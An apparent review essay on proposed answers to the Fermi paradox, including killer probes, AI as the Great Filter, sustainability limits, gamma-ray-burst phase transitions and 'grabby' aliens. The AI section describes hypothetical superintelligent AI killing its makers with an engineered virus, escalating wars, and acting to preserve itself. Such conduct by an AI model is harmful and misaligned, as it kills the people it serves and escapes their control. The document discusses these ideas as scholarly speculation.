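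Unlike Permanence, this answer does not require the civilization to lose its culture. It also has a physical advantage over some other answers. A forest uses sunlight and gives off heat, but a planet with forests does not radiate more energy than it receives. A culture that lived off natural energy flows in the same way might produce no excess heat for an infrared telescope to find.

As an answer to the paradox, however, the argument is incomplete because it does not specify how long the stage before reintegration lasts. If machine civilizations spend even a few million years building on a large scale, some should be at that stage now, unless civilizations are rare. Their structures may also outlast them. A trend that holds in a broad range of scenarios can still fail in others, and these exceptions matter a great deal because of non-exclusivity.

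### Machines that hunt

The Deadly Probes hypothesis handles exceptions better than any answer earlier in this section. It supposes that self-replicating probes like Tipler's destroy other civilizations. Some early civilization may have designed them to do this, or one probe may have become a weapon through a copying error that its descendants inherited. The probes might sweep the galaxy for targets or home in on radio signals from young civilizations.

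A single launch of killer machines is enough to silence a galaxy. This hypothesis does not require young civilizations to share a policy or a psychology, because the same machines kill all of them. In his 1983 review, David Brin concluded that it was one of only two hypotheses consistent with both the observations and non-exclusivity.

Any account of destructive probes must explain why we are still here. Oxygen has marked the Earth's atmosphere as unusual for roughly two billion years, so the probes must ignore planets that merely have life. If they react to radio, our survival is less surprising, because we have been broadcasting for about a century and a probe more than 50 light years away could not yet have received our signals and reached us.

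The version with a copying error has a further problem, because errors that can turn an explorer into a weapon can also produce probes that only copy themselves as fast as possible. Over billions of years these should outnumber the rest and take apart many planets, probably including ours. Error correction good enough to prevent this would also have prevented the original accident. Probes built as weapons, with reliable copying, do not have this problem.

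Carl Sagan and William Newman warned in the 1980s that uncontrolled replicating probes would endanger the whole galaxy, and thought advanced civilizations might therefore choose not to build them. Ivliev replies that a cautious civilization could limit copying and inspect the copies. Neither point weakens the Deadly Probes hypothesis much, because it requires only one careless or hostile builder. Ćirković still prefers his gamma-ray burst hypothesis, because we understand how such an explosion could affect a galaxy and know nothing about how the probes would operate.

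### AI as the Great Filter

A civilization can also destroy itself. *Fermi's Paradox* names biotechnology, nanotechnology, geoengineering and artificial intelligence as possible causes in addition to nuclear war, and finds that they have the same problem with non-exclusivity.

Garrett (2024), in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, suggests why AI might have more uniform effects. The economist Robin Hanson used the term Great Filter for whatever makes it very unlikely that dead matter leads to a visible, expanding civilization. Garrett suggests that the filter is AI, because computing improves faster than space travel. AI can advance through data and processing power, while settling other planets requires overcoming limits of energy, materials and biology. Every technical civilization would then face superintelligent AI while it still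 lived on one planet, so there would be no survivors elsewhere to learn from the disaster.

On this view, civilizations last 100 to 200 years after they become detectable. Garrett combines this lifetime with optimistic values for the rest of the Drake equation, which estimates the number of communicating civilizations by multiplying the rate of star formation by a series of factors, including how long a civilization transmits. With these values, one civilization appears in the galaxy every century and only one or two are transmitting at any time, so radio searches would probably have missed them.

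Garrett describes two kinds of disaster. In one, rival groups put AI in charge of weapons, a conflict escalates faster than anyone intended, and a nuclear war destroys both the civilization and its machines. In the other, a superintelligent AI finds its makers a nuisance and kills them, for example with an engineered virus.

An AI that replaces its makers would not obviously produce silence. Katja Grace, who works on forecasting AI, is among those who have objected that such an AI could also expand through space, and that we should then see it. Grace (2010) argues in *SIA doomsday*, on separate grounds, that a significant part of the Great Filter lies ahead of us. But on this objection an expanding AI cannot be that part, since the filter is supposed to prevent visible expansion. *Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse*, a forum post, likewise distinguishes self-annihilation from a future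 in which indifferent machines consume resources without limit.

The objection depends on how fast the AI spreads. If it sets out from a galaxy ten million light years away at half the speed of light, its light begins to reach us ten million years before it does. At 99% of the speed of light, the warning shrinks to about 100,000 years, which still gives astronomers a long time to notice it. Only an AI expanding at extremely close to the speed of light could arrive with almost no warning.

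Garrett comes close to making the objection himself. He says a postbiological civilization would be especially well suited to space exploration and could spread throughout the galaxy. He then treats the absence of Type II and Type III civilizations as support for a filter. That absence does support a filter, but it counts against the version in which the AI survives and thrives.

The astronomer Sergey Popov argued in 2026 that civilizations will hand their most complex decisions to AI, and that a rational AI would see little point in galactic expansion if the motive were prestige or romance. Ivliev agrees about prestige but replies that what is rational depends on one's goals. An AI that wants to preserve knowledge, or itself, has a practical reason to send something to other stars. If AIs differ in their goals, some will probably do so.

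The objection doesn't apply to an AI catastrophe that leaves nothing behind that can expand. Garrett's nuclear war is one example. Another is an AI that kills its makers while it still depends on them for electricity, spare parts and new chips, and then breaks down. Garrett finds it hard to imagine a superintelligence with that weakness, so this AI would have to be able to design a virus but unable to run a power station. The objection also wouldn't apply to a permanent dictatorship that used AI to forbid expansion, although Ćirković notes that some totalitarian states might expand aggressively instead.

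Any of these could happen to one civilization, but to explain the silence they would have to happen to nearly all of them. At Garrett's rate of one new civilization per century, 50 million would have appeared in the galaxy over the last five billion years. If 99.99% of them destroyed themselves along with their machines, 5,000 would still have survived. Many biologists think that intelligent life is far rarer than Garrett's optimistic figures imply. If they are right, the proportion lost need not be nearly so high, but then the silence would be mostly due to the rarity of intelligent life rather than to AI.

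## What the silence implies for humanity's future, and whether the inference holds

If humanity is typical and AI destroys nearly every civilization that invents it, AI will probably destroy ours. The same reasoning applies to any other fate that would explain the silence. *Fermi's Paradox* says the correct solution is "certain to tell us something about the future of humanity".

Non-exclusivity makes the forecast for humanity severe. A fate that happens to 99.99% of civilizations would leave a typical newcomer only one chance in 10,000 of escaping, and even that fate might not be common enough to explain the silence.

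### What each family forecasts

If the rare-Earth answers are right, the hardest steps are mostly behind us. Robin Hanson worked out an example in 1998, which Wilman, Nicholson and Haqq-Misra (2026), in *The Great Filter*, retrace. Hanson listed nine biological steps. Each took about 0.3 billion years on Earth but would typically take 30 billion, so a planet has roughly a 1% chance of completing any one of them that quickly. He added two more conditions at 1% each: a suitable star and planet, and a civilization that does not destroy itself. The chance that a given star produces a civilization that settles its galaxy is then

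0.01^11 = 10^-22.

The observable universe has about 10^22 stars, so we should expect about one such civilization. But one of the eleven factors, a 99% chance of self-destruction, still lies ahead of us. If Earth is rare, humanity could still have a long future, but its survival isn't assured.

This is why the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in 2008 that he hoped Mars would turn out to be lifeless. If life began independently on two planets around one star, its origin is probably easy, and the Great Filter is more likely to lie ahead of us. Martian microbes related to life on Earth would be much weaker evidence, since rocks thrown up by impacts might have carried life from one planet to the other.

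Explanations of the silence in which civilizations generally destroy themselves imply that ours probably will too. *Fermi's Paradox* notes in a footnote that humans had by then survived for more than sixty years after inventing nuclear weapons, which is some evidence against the idea that civilizations destroy themselves as soon as they discover nuclear power. That evidence is very weak, because nobody would be around to record it if we had destroyed ourselves, and it isn't evidence against slower or later disasters.

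The logistic answers are more cheerful. Haqq-Misra and Baum (2009), in *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, propose that we see no one because intelligent civilizations cannot sustain exponential growth. Wilman and colleagues calculate that if human energy use grew by 2.6% a year, we would become a Type I civilization by 2350. At the same rate, we would need all of the Sun's output roughly 900 years later, and the output of the whole galaxy about 1,000 years after that. This growth has to stop, because light takes 100,000 years to cross the galaxy and we could not spread across it faster than that.

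But a civilization does not need exponential growth to settle the galaxy, since even a slowly advancing frontier would cross it in a small fraction of the galaxy's age. Ćirković considers the sustainability solution related to his own city-state hypothesis, and concedes that both have trouble with non-exclusivity and with the absence of visible engineering.

He does argue that compact successors could last. Stars turn less than 1% of their mass into usable energy by fusion, while the gravity of a dead star holds at least ten times as much. A very efficient civilization could therefore live on local resources for cosmological lengths of time. If we are typical, our distant descendants would be machines or uploaded minds that stay near home, use few resources and live for a very long time.

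Ćirković treats this prospect as something to plan for. Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome basic human limits, and in *On the Importance of SETI for Transhumanism* he complains that some of them dismiss the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. He argues that we can only learn which of our limits are fundamental by comparing ourselves with other forms of life. The search might also show us how older civilizations survived, which matters because impacts and supervolcanoes will eventually kill any species that stays where it is.

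According to Wright, *The Great Silence* likewise holds that humans must expand into space and use its resources to survive. This is in tension with Ćirković's long opposition to the idea of galactic empires, but the two views are compatible if the expansion is modest, since a few settlements around the Sun would protect humanity against an impact on the Earth.

### The phase transition

The "Astrobiological Phase Transition" would give us a future that no older civilization has had. It builds on James Annis's proposal that gamma-ray bursts reset the development of life. A burst produces nitrogen oxides in a planet's upper atmosphere, which destroy the ozone layer for thousands of years, and cosmic rays that arrive later do more damage. Annis estimated that the rate of bursts falls by a factor of e roughly every billion years.

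Frequent gamma-ray bursts repeatedly set back complex life. Once the typical gap between bursts exceeds the time that intelligence needs to evolve, civilizations can appear on many planets at about the same time. The galaxy then goes from nearly dead to full of intelligent life within the 1 to 100 million years that settlement takes. Ćirković thinks we live just before or during this change.

On this account, we see no one because no one has had time to become visible, so the silence does not imply a disaster ahead. This account also removes what Ćirković calls the "see-saw" in Hanson's argument, on which optimism about life elsewhere requires pessimism about ourselves, so finding microbes on Mars would no longer be bad news. The worry would instead be rivals, and Ćirković describes searching for them as a way to gain strategic information in a contest for the galaxy's resources.

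This requires planets to develop at nearly the same pace. About 66 million years passed between the impact that killed the dinosaurs and the first human radio telescope. A planet that took 10% less time after the same disaster would have a lead of nearly 7 million years, longer than the shortest estimates for settling the galaxy. If many planets started again together, some would probably be that far ahead.

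The astronomy has also become less favourable to the idea of a transition. Wilman and colleagues cite an estimate that catastrophic bursts struck the Earth's location about once per billion years when the planet formed, and strike about 0.2 times per billion years now. The rate has therefore fallen fivefold in 4.5 billion years, whereas Annis's rate of decline would give a drop of about ninetyfold. If bursts arrive at random and complex life needs half a billion quiet years to produce a civilization, about as long as it took here, a planet's chance of getting that quiet period rises from 61% at the old rate to 90% at the new one. That increase is too small to count as a transition. If life needs three billion quiet years, the chance rises from 5% to 55%, and the idea looks much more plausible.

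Bursts also come out in jets only a few degrees wide, so many of them would be needed to reset a large part of the galaxy, and they would hit different planets at different times. By the same estimates, the danger is higher in the galaxy's outskirts. This weakens the case that the rim is a safe place to live, although machines might withstand a burst better than animals.

Vukotić and Ćirković (2012), in *Astrobiological Complexity with Probabilistic Cellular Automata*, modelled the galaxy's habitable ring as a flat grid. Each cell changes state with a probability that can depend on its own state and its neighbours'. They conclude that the results give a cautious reason to keep searching. But they chose "Copernican" input values, so the model can't be used to test whether the Earth is typical. Wilman and colleagues think answering the question requires new simulations that combine the galaxy's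 history of star formation with the effects of bursts on atmospheres.

Ćirković admits that the idea places us in a special epoch, but in *Close Encounters of the Philosophical Kind* (2016) he argues that this need not violate Copernicanism. Supercivilizations might be common averaged over all time but absent now because they take so long to develop. If so, humanity could reasonably hope to become one.

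### Requirements that no answer can meet

The philosophers Hepçağlayan, Watkins and Powell argued in 2020 that no plausible solution satisfies all the requirements in *The Great Silence*. They listed the requirements that each of 37 answers violates, covering the 36 that Ćirković grades plus the Hermit Hypothesis. "Living on the Rim" violates non-exclusivity because it works only if practically all advanced civilizations prefer the cold. Transcendence violates non-exclusivity and gradualism because it works only if nearly all of them go through the same sudden change.

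The difficulty comes from how Ćirković sets up the problem. A successful answer has to give up at least one of his assumptions, because keeping them all would leave the contradiction in place. If giving one up counts as a failure, every answer fails. The three philosophers conclude that the standards for judging answers need revision.

Ćirković had partly anticipated this. *Fermi's Paradox* treats some assumptions as easier to give up than others, with gradualism the easiest. In the philosophers' table, the phase transition and Deadly Probes violate only gradualism. But someone then has to justify how much weight each assumption gets, which may be why the book's grades look subjective.

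The inference assumes that a hypothesis that explains the silence also predicts our future. Relaxing non-exclusivity shows that these are separate questions. Suppose 90% of civilizations move to the cold. The other 10% would break the silence, so the hypothesis would fail to answer Fermi's paradox, but it would still be a good forecast for us. An answer can also explain the silence without helping us predict our future much, as with the rare-Earth answers.

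Powell has separately criticised the use of Copernicanism in biology, and there is good reason to doubt that it applies there. Astronomers can compare the Sun with billions of other stars, but biologists know only one history of life. Everyone who asks how common intelligence is lives on a planet where it evolved, whether that happens on one planet in ten or one in 10^20. Our existence therefore doesn't show that the Earth's biology is typical, even if its star and orbit are.

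Ćirković nevertheless expects the time intelligence took to evolve on Earth to be close to the median for the universe. This assumes that evolution elsewhere tends towards similar results. Stephen Jay Gould thought such results were largely accidental, while Simon Conway Morris thinks evolution repeatedly converges on the same solutions, including intelligence. The evidence from Earth is mixed. Eyes evolved many times, but all plants, animals and fungi descend from one lineage of complex cells, and only one species has built radio telescopes.

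Powell's criticism weakens the forecast less than it weakens the paradox, because humanity could be a typical civilization even if Earth is a very unusual planet.

### Whether there is a silence to explain

Wright questions two premises that he thinks *The Great Silence* asserts almost without argument: that some ancient civilization would by now dominate the Milky Way's energy budget, and that we could hardly have failed to notice. Besides the answer that we are just not listening, he suggests that near-complete Dyson spheres may be rare for economic, engineering and physical reasons.

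Wright has a good case on the second premise for radio, where searches have barely begun. Ćirković likes to quote Kardashev's remark that nobody has found extraterrestrials because nobody has really looked. The infrared surveys make Wright's case harder to sustain for civilizations that use most of a galaxy's starlight, but he doubts that such civilizations exist.

Neither answer is very bad news for humanity. If large Dyson spheres are impractical, we probably won't build one, but that engineering limit doesn't threaten our survival. If we haven't listened, we have no evidence of silence from which to infer anything about our future.

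### Replacing single guesses with ranges

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, accept that the sky looks empty but argue that this should not surprise us. They attribute the surprise to the habit of putting a single best guess for each factor into the Drake equation.

In their illustration, nine unknown factors multiply together to give the chance that a star produces a civilization. Each factor could be anywhere between 0 and 0.2. Using the midpoint of 0.1 for all nine gives a one-in-a-billion chance per star, or an expected 100 civilizations among 100 billion stars. The chance of an empty galaxy would then be about 3.7 × 10^-44. But if one draws each factor at random from its range and repeats the calculation many times, 21% of the galaxies come out empty, because a few low draws are enough to make civilizations extremely rare.

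The origin of life is by far the most uncertain factor in estimating how many civilizations the galaxy contains. Sandberg and colleagues centre their estimate on one origin per habitable planet, with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. The average number of detectable civilizations in the galaxy is then 27 million, but the median is 0.32. Before considering any searches, they put the chance that we are alone at 52% for the galaxy and 38% for the observable universe. The lack of detections raises these figures to between 53% and 99.6% for the galaxy and between 39% and 85% for the observable universe. The absence of any settlement raises them much more than silence from nearby stars does. If there is a serious chance that we are systematically missing the signs, as Wright suspects, the figures fall back towards their original values.

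Sandberg and colleagues still found a 30% chance that we are alone in the galaxy when they drew values at random from earlier published estimates. This calculation did not rely on their spread of 50 orders of magnitude, which may look like a way to get the desired result. *SSC Journal Club* (2018), a blog commentary, concluded that if the reasoning is right, there is no Fermi paradox. The silence would still have some cause, but we would have much less reason to propose an exotic one.

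The calculation also weakens the inference from the silence to our own future. When evidence suggests that a product of several factors is smaller than we thought, we should lower our estimate most for the factor we knew least about. The median estimate for how often life begins falls by a factor of between 7 and 10^37, while the estimate for how long civilizations last falls by a factor of about two at most. Sandberg and colleagues conclude that the silence is only very weak evidence that we will soon go extinct.

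They say this could change if we narrowed the uncertainty about life's past to less than seven orders of magnitude, or if the fraction of civilizations that are detectable turned out to be radically uncertain. They let that fraction range only from 1% to 100%, whereas most postbiological answers imply that it is close to zero. The calculation therefore doesn't refute those answers, but it removes much of the motive for them, since people mostly entertain them to explain the silence.

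Ćirković, whom Sandberg and colleagues thank for his input, has a quite different view of the origin of life. According to Wright, he thinks astrobiology has greatly narrowed the uncertainty in every term of the Drake equation. *Fermi's Paradox* cites how quickly life appeared on the young Earth. It also argues that anyone who puts the chance of a natural origin at 10^-100 should find a supernatural one more likely, because nobody can be that sure that nature is all there is. This argument has some force against someone certain of the tiny number, but Sandberg and colleagues only say that such numbers are possible. They also point out that life's early start is weaker evidence than it seems, since only planets where life began early enough can have observers.

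Another way of reasoning about observers, the self-indication assumption, brings the pessimism back. It favours hypotheses on which more observers exist in our situation, and therefore worlds where many planets reach our stage. In those worlds, something must usually stop them later. Katja Grace used this reasoning to argue for a filter ahead of us, but philosophers disagree about whether to accept the assumption.

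### Why we are early

In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) start from the date when humanity appeared. If intelligence requires n hard steps, the chance that a planet completes them within a time T grows as T^n. With their middle estimate of n = 6, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long has a million times the chance. About 95% of stars outlast the Sun, some lasting 2,000 times as long, so nearly all civilizations should appear long after us.

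Hanson and colleagues explain humanity's early appearance by proposing that "grabby" civilizations expand, visibly change the space they hold and prevent newcomers from arising there. Anyone who finds an empty sky must have appeared before the universe filled up. Our earliness would be much less puzzling if planets around small, long-lived stars were uninhabitable, as many astronomers suspect because of flares and other problems. Hanson and colleagues reply that life might develop there in other ways, for example on ocean worlds.

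If such civilizations exist, we might expect to see them. But a civilization that expands at speed s has already arrived from some of the places where we could have seen it start. If we ignore cosmic expansion and assume that starting points are spread evenly through space and time, the share that we could see but that has not yet reached us is

1 − (s/c)³,

where c is the speed of light. This is 96% at a third of the speed of light and 27% at nine-tenths. An empty sky therefore suggests fast expansion, and Hanson and colleagues estimate more than half the speed of light. Grabby civilizations would now hold 40 to 50% of the universe, and our descendants could meet one in about 200 million to 2 billion years.

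The model produces an effect much like Ćirković's phase transition, but without gamma-ray bursts. If n = 6 and we ignore places that are already occupied, about eleven times as many civilizations would have appeared by today as had appeared by the time the Earth formed.

It also brings back the trade-off that Ćirković objected to, in which more alien civilizations mean a lower chance that we will expand. Suppose that one in R quiet civilizations becomes grabby. If we are typical, our own chance is 1/R. We can expect even one other civilization in our galaxy's entire past only if R is over 10,000, and the required R grows in proportion to the number of civilizations. A thousand city-states at the galaxy's rim would therefore need an R above ten million, and our chance of expanding across the universe would be less than one in ten million. One of the researchers ran a Twitter poll in which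 the median estimate of R for humanity was about 2.5, or a 40% chance.

A low chance of becoming grabby doesn't necessarily mean we will go extinct, because our descendants might prefer to stay small, as Ćirković expects. Hanson and colleagues accept this possibility, but point out that in many of the futures where we don't expand, it is because we died out or became permanently limited.

Their estimates also depend on expansion being visible. They allow that the changes might be too subtle for us to have noticed, in which case we could not infer from an empty sky how fast anyone is expanding. Ivliev makes a similar point about machines that spread quietly. The model would still limit the number of expanding civilizations, but our failure to see a frontier would be weaker evidence that none exists.
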